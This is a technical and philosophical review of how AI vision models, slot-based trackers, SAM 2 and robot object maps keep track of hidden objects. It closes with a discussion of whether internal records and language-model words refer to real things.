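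When the box had moved, having seen a ball made Cosmos more likely to predict one somewhere in the scene, but Cosmos had not tied the ball to the box. The evidence was 20.1 nats stronger than for a box that had never held a ball, which would have looked like tracking if that had been the only control. Compared with the exit control, however, the evidence was 2.7 nats weaker after one second and 10.3 nats weaker after two.

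### Training that changes what persists

Further training can produce some object permanence, and what is hidden during training affects what kind. V-JEPA 2 originally trained with tube masks, which hide the same block in every frame of a clip. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on ordinary video with a mixture that included masks starting partway through, so that visible things could become hidden. The ViT-H model then kept a hidden moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one until the end of the clip. But the predictor had mostly learned that hidden things stay where they were last seen. When Xie and Alanwar added a third version of each scene, in which the ball had stopped at that point, it matched the predictions best in 77% of scenes after 0.8 seconds.

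After more training with tube masks alone, the smallest model kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost most stationary ones. Tube masks therefore don't by themselves prevent a model from keeping a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar haven't worked out which difference between their training and Meta's caused the change.

After only 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with balls and boxes, ViT-H's predictor favoured the ball in every scene, however long the box had been closed, but almost never in the controls. The model's IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. These results may suggest that the model had learned object permanence and that IntPhys had measured the improvement.

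But training on similar scenes without the box task raised the IntPhys score just as much, while leaving P(present) for a ball in a closed box at 0.30 or below. Xie and Alanwar also trained versions on scenes in which nothing moved, or in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame. They scored each version on IntPhys in two ways, with a fixed context of two frames and with the lowest surprise over several context lengths:

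| Extra training scenes | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | P(present), moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

With two frames, a model whose extra training included no motion nearly matched the best one, though it usually lost track of a moving ball. With the other scoring rule, the version trained on random jumps scored slightly higher than it. A higher IntPhys score is therefore not evidence that a model has become better at keeping hidden objects. This applies most clearly to these versions of V-JEPA 2, because Xie and Alanwar's second scoring rule did not reproduce the published results for V-JEPA models.

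The belief probe has a similar weakness when the training scenes resemble the test scenes. The model trained on random jumps kept a hidden stationary ball in 88% to 100% of scenes, although no object in its extra training had stayed in place. It may have learned to copy what was last visible, or only adapted to the style of the drawings. The score of 1.00 for boxes also comes from scenes like those in training, although scores were still between 0.85 and 0.97 over backgrounds from real video.

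The predictor used another shortcut in a test with real hands: it learned to predict a coin in a hand that had once held one. Xie and Alanwar added artificial coins to videos of hands closing and opening. After training on hands that had either held a coin or never held one, the predictor favoured a coin in 75% of the hands that should have had one, but also in every hand from which the coin had been taken before the hand closed.

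Adding such removals to the training data and also training the encoder fixed this on the few new clips available. Only three of the eight main test events included a removal, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. These models could tell a hidden coin from a removed one, but their IntPhys scores dropped to between 27% and 31%, well below chance.

### Objects that leave the camera's view

An object can also go out of sight because the camera turns away. In *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma (2026) tested this case with 360-degree videos, which show what the object does after it leaves an ordinary camera's view. They cropped each video to an ordinary view in which an object appears and then leaves the frame, and asked 12 models to produce a second view that follows the object throughout. The models are called "4D" because they reconstruct or generate three-dimensional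 scenes that change over time.

A frame counted towards a model's permanence score if a tracking program could still find the object and a vision-language model confirmed that it was there. All the models that could be compared scored lower once the object had left the input view. For moving objects, the video generator GEN3C fell from 96% to 87%, and Argus, which generates 360-degree video, fell from 99% to 62%. One reconstruction model fell from 96% to 4%.

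GEN3C carries what it has already seen over to the new view and then fills in the gaps, which probably helps it keep the object. Keeping the object in the right place was harder. He and colleagues scored position by

$$\text{Cont} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert c_t^{\text{pred}} - c_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{A}}\right)$$

where $c_t^{\text{pred}}$ and $c_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the centres of the object in the generated and real views, and $A$ is its average area in the real one. GEN3C's score for moving objects fell from 89% to 65%. A constant error of a little under half the object's width would give 65%, so GEN3C often produced the object but put it in the wrong place.

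*Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (Yin, Cai et al., 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain the direction of an object that has left the view. In the videos, the camera moved through rooms where nothing else moved. The researchers trained a probe to predict the object's direction relative to the camera's final position, using the model's activations and a description of the object taken from earlier frames. Across ten models, the average error ranged from 33 to 71 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses.

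A probe's error can be fairly small even if the model doesn't remember the object, because the view of a room can suggest where an unseen sofa is likely to be. Yin and colleagues therefore also gave the probe activations from the last frame alone. Using the full video instead reduced the error by about 10 degrees for V-JEPA 2 and for the video generator Wan, which suggests that they carry information forward from earlier frames. VideoMAE had a lower error than either, at 36 degrees, but the earlier frames brought no clear benefit. Fast3R had the lowest error, though it had been trained on some of the test rooms.

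The four video generators in this study had errors of 56 to 71 degrees. A generator that brings an object back may still not have tracked what happened to it while it was out of view. Yin and colleagues cite work finding that video world models usually resume an unseen event where it left off. For example, a kettle that was about to boil when the camera turned away would still be about to boil when the camera turned back. Neither study tested closed commercial video generators, which may do better or worse.

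### Learning permanence from where objects reappear

A model can learn where hidden objects go without position labels, because many of the objects come back into view. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a model with slots, a small set of vectors that compete to represent the objects in a scene. Ordinary slot models update every slot in every frame, so when an object disappears, its slot soon represents something visible instead.

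To detect that an object has gone, iSEE compares the attention its slot receives now, $e_t$, with the most it has received before:

$$\hat e_t = \frac{e_t}{\max_{t' < t} e_{t'}}$$

When this ratio drops below a threshold near the object's last position, iSEE freezes the slot's record of the object's appearance but keeps updating the object's position. A separate component follows whatever is now at the last position, such as a cone that has covered the object, and moves its estimate of the hidden object's position along with it. This component learns only from where the object later reappears.

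In artificial videos from a fixed camera, iSEE returned objects to their original slots after 86% of the periods when they were out of sight, compared with 32% for the model it extends. While a container carried a hidden object, iSEE scored 79 out of 100 for locating the object, compared with 42 for assuming it had stayed where it was last visible. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both failed in this situation, but the tests differ too much to compare the numbers directly. iSEE did worse on real driving videos, where it returned cars to their original slots 48% of the time, compared with 87% for a tracker trained with labels.

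iSEE sometimes attaches a hidden object's slot to another object that looks like it. The belief probe can't reveal this kind of mistake because its scenes contain only one ball, so a model can pass by expecting *a* ball in the right place. A stricter version would put a red ball in one of two identical boxes and a blue ball in the other, then close the boxes and swap them in full view. The tester would compare the prediction for each box with a red-ball version and a blue-ball version. A model that remembers only that both boxes contain balls couldn't tell which colour belongs in which.

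## Building object tracking into a model with slots and explicit trackers

Most of the models in the earlier tests had no dedicated place to keep a record of an object, so any record had to emerge during training. A designer can instead build in such a place, for example by giving the network slots, the competing vectors that iSEE uses. Another option is to attach an explicit tracker, a program that follows a chosen object or keeps a list of every object it has found.

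### How Slot Attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the algorithm behind most slot models. It turns the vectors of an image's patches into a chosen number of slots, $K$:

1. Draw a starting vector for each slot at random from one learned distribution.
2. Compute a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each patch $i$, and a query $q_j$ from each slot $j$.
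3. Divide each patch among the slots, according to how well its key matches their queries.
4. For each slot, average the patches' values, weighted by the shares it received.
5. Feed this average into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that determines how much of the slot's old content to keep.
6. Compute new queries from the updated slots and repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

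In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{k_i \cdot q_l/\sqrt{D}}}, \qquad u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

where $D$ is the length of the keys and queries. In ordinary attention, the shares that one query gives to all the tokens add up to one, so two queries can both concentrate on the same token. Here the shares of one patch add up to one across the slots. Whatever one slot gains, the others lose.

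The slots are trained without labels. A decoder produces a picture and a mask from each slot and combines them into a copy of the original image, and training optimizes only the accuracy of that copy. All slots use the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, which is why Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files.

### One round by hand

Suppose two identical mugs cover two patches each, and the patches differ only in horizontal position. The left mug's patches are at −2 and −1, and the right mug's are at 1 and 2. For simplicity, each patch's position is both its key and its value, each slot is a single number that is also its query, and the average replaces the slot's previous value. By chance, slot A starts at 0.2 and slot B at 0.6, both to the right of centre.

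| Patch | Match with A | Match with B | Share to A | Share to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left mug, −2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Left mug, −1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right mug, 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Right mug, 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Slot A's new value is the weighted average

$$\frac{0.69(-2) + 0.60(-1) + 0.40(1) + 0.31(2)}{0.69 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.31} = -0.48$$

and slot B's is 0.48. In the third round, slot A takes 98% and 87% of the left mug's patches, and the slots end up at −1.33 and 1.33. With ordinary attention, the first round would have moved them to 0.49 and 1.22, so both would be heading for the right mug and neither for the left.

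The separation depends on position and on the random start. If the patches of the two mugs carried no position, they would match each slot equally well, and the slots could not separate the mugs. Two slots with the same starting value would remain identical.

On computer-drawn scenes of up to six simple objects, Slot Attention grouped the pixels almost perfectly, scoring 98.8% on a scale where chance is 0. A network with ordinary layers in place of Slot Attention scored 60.4%.

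### From pictures to video

If Slot Attention starts afresh on every frame, the slot that holds your mug in one frame may hold the other mug in the next. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, fixed this with a model called SAVi, in which each slot starts from its value in the last frame:

$$\hat S_t = \mathrm{correct}(S_t, \text{frame}_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \mathrm{predict}(\hat S_t)$$

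SAVi's correction step is Slot Attention. Its prediction step is a small transformer that estimates how the slots will change, including when objects collide or otherwise interact. On simple artificial videos, SAVi scored 92.8% on a measure that penalises a slot for switching objects partway through, while Slot Attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%.

A SAVi slot does roughly what Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs thought an object file does. The model uses the slot's predicted contents to find the object in the new frame (correspondence), still has the old contents available (reviewing), and merges old and new in a recurrent update (impletion). A user can start a slot from a rough position in the first frame, much as a flash marks the targets for people in a tracking experiment. SAVi tolerated errors in that position of up to about 20% of an object's average size.

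Slots are less like Pylyshyn's indexes when objects look the same. An index stays on its object without using a description, whereas a slot finds its object by matching stored contents, which mix appearance and position. If two identical mugs cross, their patches match both slots about equally well, and only the predicted motion can keep each slot with its mug. Kipf and colleagues show a crowded scene in which SAVi's slots swap objects.

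### How slots go wrong

The designer chooses the number of slots, and one number rarely suits every scene. Two objects share a slot when there are too few, and spare slots split an object when there are too many, putting a mug in one slot and its handle in another. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, found that a model trained only to reconstruct its input used nearly the same number of slots for every video, however many objects there were.

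Some models learn which slots to switch off, and others merge slots with similar contents. Merging is risky for a tracker because it could combine the slots of two identical mugs. There also isn't always one right number of slots. SAVi followed a pair of toy fists with one slot when Kipf and colleagues drew one box around both, and with two slots when they drew two boxes.

Slots can also capture something other than objects. In one of five training runs on pictures of Tetris-like blocks, Locatello and colleagues' model divided the image into stripes. On realistic videos without hints, SAVi's slots stuck to fixed regions of the picture. Kipf and colleagues made the slots follow objects by marking the objects in the first frame and training SAVi to predict optical flow, the motion of each pixel, instead of colours. SAVi's successor, *SAVi++* (2022), learned from sparse depth measurements.

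Slot Attention can also rely heavily on colour to separate objects. It scored 91.3% on pictures of coloured flat shapes but 69.4% when all the shapes were white on black. Its score barely fell on grey versions of the three-dimensional scenes, where shading still separates the objects.

To stop slots from exchanging objects, Manasyan and colleagues added a training loss in a model they call SlotContrast. It rewards each slot $i$ for resembling itself in the previous frame more than any other slot:

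$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\,s_t^i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_{t-1}^i,\,s_t^k)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two slots, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other slots in the batch of videos. On artificial videos of household objects, the loss raised the grouping score for whole videos from 49.7 to 69.3. When the loss compared slots only within one video, the score rose to 54.8, partly because a model can lower that version of the loss by giving its slots different starting values.

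This loss should help least with objects that look alike. The loss is high when a mug's slot and a spoon's slot swap objects, because both slots change a lot. But if two identical mugs pass each other and their slots swap mugs, neither slot changes much, so the loss barely increases.

SlotContrast also loses track of most hidden objects. In scenes where objects disappeared completely, its masks overlapped with the true outlines by 21% on average, compared with 16% without the contrastive loss.

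### Keeping a slot while its object is hidden

Slot Attention causes much of this loss. Suppose your mug is behind a cereal packet, and its slot gets only 0.02 of the attention from one packet patch and 0.01 from another. Step 4 divides these shares by their total, which turns them into weights of two thirds and one third, so the slot receives a full-strength update based entirely on the packet. After a few frames the slot represents the packet, and when the mug reappears, a different slot represents the mug.

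Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, gave each slot a gate to prevent this. (TSA stands for temporal slot activation.) A small network looks at the slot's proposed new value $\tilde s_t$ and a summary of its history, then outputs an activation $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \alpha_t\,\tilde s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,s_{t-1}$$

An activation of 0 leaves the slot unchanged. The gate has to close almost completely because errors build up over time. At $\alpha = 0.05$, only 36% of the original content is left after 20 frames, compared with 82% at $\alpha = 0.01$. A low activation also reduces the slot's influence on the decoder, so that training doesn't push a hidden mug's slot to help draw the packet. The gate learns without labels for when objects are visible, using one penalty on the average activation and another on values between open and closed.

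On OVIS, a collection of real videos with crowded scenes and frequent occlusion, TSA scored 36.2 on HOTA, a measure out of 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities. The best earlier slot model scored 8.1. Nguyen and colleagues also split the results of one training run by how long the object was out of sight:

| Frames out of sight | Best earlier slot model | TSA |
|---|---|---|
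| None | 7.2 | 36.6 |
| 1–10 | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| 11–20 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| More than 20 | 3.7 | 23.7 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to slots that survive occlusion. The table only partly supports this. TSA loses a smaller share of its score over long gaps (35%, compared with 49%), but it also scores about five times higher on objects that never disappear, which protecting hidden objects can't explain. A more likely reason is that the gate lets spare slots switch off instead of splitting what is visible. Without the penalty on average activation, the score fell back to between 7 and 8.

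Freezing a slot also freezes the object's position, so if someone carries the mug away inside a box, the stored position will be wrong. The iSEE model from the last section avoids this by storing appearance and position separately. Paudel and colleagues built it on SlotContrast, and adding only their rule for freezing a slot raised the share of objects that returned to their own slot from 32% to 78%. Freezing therefore accounts for most of the model's ability to recognise an object when it reappears, while the separate position tracks the object while it is hidden.

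### Whether segmentation models make slots unnecessary

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that general segmentation models now outperform slots at separating objects, the task researchers usually test slots on. These models learn from images with outlined objects and can outline things of almost any kind. On artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model's masks overlapped with the true ones by 29.9%, compared with 63.8% for a segmentation model called HQES and 69.7% for the better-known SAM. Neither segmentation model had trained on such scenes. Once the objects are outlined, a program can cut out each one, put it on a grey background and encode it by itself, so no other object can affect its vector.

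In a test of recognising birds on misleading backgrounds, classifying cut-outs raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 83.6% to 96.0%, but only when the program used the correct answer to choose which cut-out to classify. When it chose without the answer, accuracy was 86.8%. On another test, the classifier did worse with cut-outs than without them. Rubinstein and colleagues accept that selecting the relevant object remains unsolved.

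One defence of slots is that infants learn about objects without being shown the objects' outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that infants also have motion, depth and other senses, so there is no good reason to restrict a model to unlabelled pictures.

Video provides a better defence of slots. Rubinstein and colleagues tested still images, but segmentation alone doesn't track objects through a video. A model can outline both mugs perfectly in every frame without identifying which outline in the second frame is yours. TSA and iSEE do some of this tracking without outlines or identity labels, although a tracker trained with labels returned far more cars to the right record than iSEE did. The remaining case for slots is strongest where such labels don't exist.

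More recent evidence casts more doubt on how well slots store detail. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) gave language models either slots or the patch vectors the slots were computed from, and trained both versions in the same way. When asked to locate an object from a description, one language model scored 65.5 with patches and at most 43.9 with slots. Larger language models benefited more from patches than from slots.

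The researchers then kept one slot model's masks but replaced each slot with the average of the patch vectors inside its mask. The accuracy of a probe for the object's category rose from 49% to 61%. The averages were still 9 points ahead with 144 slots instead of 7, so a shortage of slots didn't cause the gap. With another slot model, the slots and the averages did equally well, which suggests that the loss depends on how the slots were trained. All these tests used still images too. A designer would do well to use a slot to keep track of an object and the patches to recover its details. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) looks for detail elsewhere, in the object representations that form inside a segmentation model as it draws a mask.

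### SAM 2's memory of past masks

SAM 2, which Nikhila Ravi and colleagues at Meta released in 2024, adds tracking to segmentation. Track, Then Bind, the system that followed cups in the shell game, uses a version of it. A user clicks on an object in one frame, and the program then processes each new frame as follows:

1. It encodes the frame into a grid of vectors.
2. These vectors attend to a memory bank, which holds the frame the user marked and, by default, the six most recent frames, each with the object's mask. The bank also holds short vectors that summarise the object.
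3. A decoder draws the object's mask in the new frame and estimates whether the object is visible at all.
4. The program adds the new frame and mask to the bank and drops the oldest of the recent ones.

The recent masks let the program follow an object that turns or changes shape, and the marked frame gives it a fixed reference. But the program doesn't estimate where a hidden object is. Once the mug has been behind the packet for longer than the recent frames cover, the program has to recognise it mainly by its appearance, and an identical mug matches equally well.

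SAM 2 also tracks each object separately. Slots compete for every patch, but nothing in SAM 2 prevents two tracks from following the same object. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that it can confuse nearby, similar-looking objects, such as identical juggling balls.

### Robot maps with a record for every object

A robot has to keep track of things that left its view minutes or days ago. *OCC4M* (Jedlicki, Dieudonné and Yang, 2026) gives the robot a pool of object records stored as ordinary data. Each record lists an object's identifier, its kind, its position in the room, the times it was first and last seen, and its movements. Two cups get separate records because kind is only one of the entries.

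In each frame, a detector finds the objects, and the program predicts where each recorded object should be if it keeps its velocity. The program then pairs detections with recorded objects of the same kind to minimize the total distance between detected and predicted positions, and rejects any pair more than 12 cm apart.

Suppose the program predicts identical cups A and B at 0 and 10 cm along a table, and the detector finds cups at 7 and 16 cm. Pairing A with 7 and B with 16 gives a total distance of $7 + 6 = 13$ cm. Pairing B with 7 and A with 16 gives $3 + 16 = 19$ cm, and 16 cm is over the limit. The program therefore chooses the first pairing. A simpler program that started with the closest pair would have matched B to the cup at 7 cm, lost A, and opened a third record for the cup at 16 cm, which already had one.

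The program keeps an object's record even when it can't find the object. If the object disappeared under a nearby cover, the program links it to that cover and uses the cover to infer the object's position. A language model takes the records as text and selects which one to act on.

In seven simulated tasks, this system identified the right objects and places 96.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a newer language model that saw all the camera frames instead. In one task, red and green cubes all turned blue and the robot had to sort them by their original colours. The system got every case right, while the frame-reading model got none right, often because it returned an incomplete plan. When the robot moved 30 cm after an object had vanished, the frame-reading model was typically off by 28.8 cm, apparently because it pointed to the object's old place in the picture. In 20 trials with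 real cups and a fixed camera, the system was right 85% of the time, compared with at most 30%.

Keeping every record forever would fill the map with objects that people have since moved. A persistence filter, a method from Rosen and colleagues, estimates the probability that an object is still where the robot last saw it. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, extend it. If the probability was $\pi$ at the last visit and an object of this sort has a chance $S$ of staying put since then, a failure to see it in a visible place changes the probability to

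$$\pi' = \frac{\pi S\,P_M}{\pi S\,P_M + (1 - \pi S)(1 - P_F)}$$

where $P_M$ is the chance of missing an object that is there and $P_F$ the chance of a false sighting. Canh and colleagues illustrate their method with values of 0.2 and 0.001 and a mug that stays in place for two days on average. If the robot saw the mug yesterday, then $\pi = 1$ and $S = e^{-1/2} = 0.61$. A miss today gives

$$\pi' = \frac{0.61 \times 0.2}{0.61 \times 0.2 + 0.39 \times 0.999} = 0.24$$

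Seeing the mug would have put the probability that it was still there above 0.99. For a fridge that stays put for ten years on average, the probability is still 0.999 after the detector fails to find it once, because a detector error is far more likely than the fridge being gone. If the mug's place is out of view, there is no new evidence, and the probability declines with time.

Each record also includes a learned estimate of how often its object moves. For the mug, one miss lowers the estimated chance that it stays put for another day from 0.61 to 0.60. If the robot finds the mug on another shelf, the mug's record keeps this history. The initial estimates come from training objects that look similar rather than from labels, because a standard recognition model's label matched the exact type of object only about a third of the time.

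The program has trouble recognizing identical objects after they move. It scores a match by similarity of appearance, plus a small bonus for being near the recorded place. If somebody swaps two identical mugs between visits, the bonus leads the program to match each record to the wrong mug and assign a high probability that the mug never moved. A better record would include the uncertainty about which mug is which.

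### Scores on the six criteria

The table applies the criteria from the human experiments to each design. Where no test covers a case, the entry follows from how the design works.

| Criterion | Video slots | SAM 2 | Robot object pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups features by object | Yes in simple scenes, but loses detail in photographs | Groups pixels; another model must read the features | Yes, for whatever the detector reports |
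| Separates look-alikes | By position, with exchanges when they cross | Usually, but can confuse close neighbours | Yes, while their paths are clear |
| Survives a change of appearance | Gradual changes are still difficult | Yes if gradual, through recent masks | Yes; recoloured cubes kept their identities |
| Survives occlusion | Only with a gate or freezing rule | Short gaps; no hidden position | Yes, including inside containers |
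| Updates the record | Every frame | Place and outline only | Place, movements and containment |
| Uses the record in behaviour | The decoder draws from it; other uses need training | Only if another program reads it | Yes, it sets the robot's target |

An experiment by Jedlicki and colleagues directly supports the last entry for the robot. They moved a cup about 20 cm while a real arm was reaching for it. The record kept tracking the cup, and the arm picked it up from its new position without another call to the language model.

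Slots suit a designer who has plenty of video but no labels, or who wants one network to both learn objects and predict their motion. Paudel and colleagues, for instance, used iSEE's position records to plan how to arrange a scene's objects into a star. The number of slots and the kinds of scene should stay close to those in training. SAM 2 is easier to use when someone can point to the target and the camera keeps running, as with a cup that stays mostly in view. It needs no further training, and a person can check its masks.

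A household robot that has to return your mug tomorrow needs the object pool, because neither of the others is designed to keep a record for that long. Engineers write the pool's rules about distance, containers and detection errors, and each rule can fail in a kitchen they didn't foresee. But when the robot brings the wrong mug, someone can check the record and find the sighting where the mistake happened.

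## Deciding whether an internal object record refers to anything outside the model

The tests so far measure whether a model keeps a stable record, not which real thing, if any, the record is about. Suppose a robot's record lists a white, chipped mug on the second shelf, but your mug is now green, smooth and in the sink. This could be a mistaken record of your mug or an accurate record of another one. Looking through the record for the sighting where it went wrong makes sense only if it is about your mug.

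A model can keep a stable record of an object that doesn't exist. Pete and Ann are invented, but the tags that link Ann to her pie would presumably look much the same if the sentence came from a witness statement about a real Ann. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words have no connection to anything. The model would probably still predict the next word well, and it might keep stable records of "entities" that don't exist.

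A speaker can also refer to something with hardly any record of it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) gives the example of Luke, who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Luke's only belief about Peano is false, since Gödel proved that result. But Luke is wrong because he is still talking about Peano.

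Probes and interventions can't settle what a record is about, because they examine only the model's internals. Two identical robots in identical kitchens could have identical activations, yet each robot's record would be about the mug in its own kitchen. (This example adapts Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where "water" refers to a different liquid that looks just like ours.) In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker, to AI. They conclude that nobody can work out what a system's outputs are about from its internal workings alone.

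### Four accounts of what fixes reference

The simplest account is that a record refers to whatever fits its description. Cappelen and Dever test this account on SmartCredit, an imaginary network that turns down a loan applicant called Lucie. The network does not use her name. It has an enormous collection of information, C, and its output amounts to "something satisfying C is high risk". The bank then assumes that Lucie satisfies C. But some of C will almost certainly be false of her, and nobody can check all of it. The account does even worse with Luke's case, where it implies that he is talking about Gödel.

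*Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (Echeverri, 2017) sets out another of Pylyshyn's objections. Suppose vision picks out your mug as "the white one". It first has to connect "white" to a particular thing. If it can do that only through another property, such as "the one on the left", it has to connect that property to a thing too, and so on forever. So at some point, vision must pick out an object without describing it.

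A causal account explains what a record refers to by its causal contact with an object. Pylyshyn's visual indexes are one version. The philosopher François Recanati has a broader one, in which a person keeps a mental file on each object they think about. A file refers to the object that supplies its information through what he calls an "epistemically rewarding" relation, such as seeing the object or hearing about it from others. As long as that relation holds, a file on Lucie refers to her even if everything in it is false.

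A file can also contain information from more than one object. Gareth Evans proposed that such a file refers to the dominant source of its information. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later a stranger settles there. The older villagers take the stranger for Turnip and call him by that name. At first they have false beliefs about the man who left, but the name comes to refer to the stranger as they learn more about him.

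The same could happen to a robot that matches your mug's record to an identical mug on visit after visit. We can't easily say on which visit the record starts referring to the other mug, since Evans didn't think dominance was a matter of counting pieces of information. Cappelen and Dever think dominance depends partly on what the people interpreting the system care about. That may be reasonable for a forecasting system that could be about the US economy or just California's. It seems less reasonable for your mug, because a change in what those people care about could then change what the record refers to, even if the robot, the mugs and the sightings stayed the same.

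According to teleosemantics, a third account, what an internal state represents depends on its history of selection. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because its ancestors survived by catching flies with that mechanism. One objection is that this history doesn't determine whether the frog represents flies or just small, dark, flying things. Another is that the account implies that Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance, would have no thoughts about anything because he has no evolutionary history.

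For a network, training can take the place of evolution. But your mug appeared in none of the training videos, so training alone can't make a record refer to it. Training can give a tracker the function of following whichever object caused the record to be opened, which explains why following the wrong mug is an error. The causal link then has to determine which object the record refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) requires both a causal history and a suitable history of selection or learning, which seems more plausible for a tracker than requiring either alone.

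In the last account, Saul Kripke argued that someone first names a thing, and each later speaker picks up the name from an earlier one. A person can thus refer to Aristotle without having met him or knowing much about him. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the person they got it from did. Without this requirement, someone who named a dog after Castro would still be referring to the Cuban leader when they used the name for the dog. The account explains a lot about public names, but it doesn't explain how an internal record could refer to an unnamed mug.

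### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be in Luke's position. The words in its training text have histories that connect them to people and things, so they are more than bare shapes. If such histories are enough for Luke to refer to Peano, they may be enough for the model to refer too. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Koch (2025) makes a similar argument for names, on which a model's words inherit their reference from its training data.

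In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) raises two objections to explaining reference by a word's history. The first is that Kripke's chain depends on speakers' intentions, and it isn't clear that a language model has any. The second is that a word's history doesn't single out one thing. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is in the word's history, but oxygen is in that history too, since every encounter with water is also an encounter with oxygen. Ostertag considers whether chemists' usage could settle the matter, but chemists mean different things by "water" in different experiments. Choosing which use to follow seems to require the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to replace.

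The same problem arises for a mug, since most sightings of a mug are also sightings of its handle. For a tracker, a researcher can at least get evidence by breaking the handle off and checking which piece the record follows.

Grindrod tries to explain reference without appealing to intentions. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and add information about it, from its consumers, who rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models can use names as consumers but never as producers. Evans still required intentions, mainly to settle which meaning a speaker has in mind when a word has several. Grindrod suggests that the rest of the conversation might settle this instead. Some models gave answers that merged two people called Michael Jordan, and such an answer would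 be a hard case for that proposal.

This is a good account of public names, and it extends fairly naturally to private objects. If you tell a text-only assistant that your mug is the one with the chip, you are the producer and the assistant is the consumer. Recanati counts testimony as a link, so the assistant's record can be about your mug. If you made the mug up, the record doesn't refer to anything, though it may be just as stable.

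Coelho Mollo and Millière give training a larger role in determining reference. They argue that predicting the next word is a task about words, but that a model gains a function involving the world when people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod objects that it would be odd for this fairly marginal step to make the difference, since models produced impressive text before it. That objection relies on models like GPT-3, and it has less force against a model that spends much of its training editing real files and being rewarded for the results.

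### Names that a model invents

A library contains words that refer to Shakespeare, but only because people wrote them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference and show how even a new sentence from a language model could have it. A new name is harder to explain this way. They asked ChatGPT to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but nobody is likely to have called him that in the training data, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

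The reference might still come from people, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Models without such training could probably do the task too.
- **The model's makers.** Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be strange if only one team's copy produced meaningful names.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random process could have produced the same prompt.
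- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. But a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into sand, and that sentence has no meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. On a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The example is therefore evidence of intentions only to the extent that one finds interpretationism credible. Grindrod points out that Lederman and Mahowald define non-derivative reference as something only an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. This definition excludes a system that refers in its own right but has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

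Marion Starlight is also weak evidence for intentions because the description account easily explains the case. The facts fit Robespierre, so a reader can work out who the name refers to. A harder test would ask the model to give only *false* facts about its chosen person and then reveal who it was. If the model hasn't written its choice down anywhere, it may not have made one, so the tester should ask the last question many times, starting from the same text each time. If the model answers Robespierre, then Newton, then Cleopatra, "Marion Starlight" referred to nobody. If it nearly always answers Robespierre, the tester should try texts the model wrote about other people, in case Robespierre is just its usual answer.

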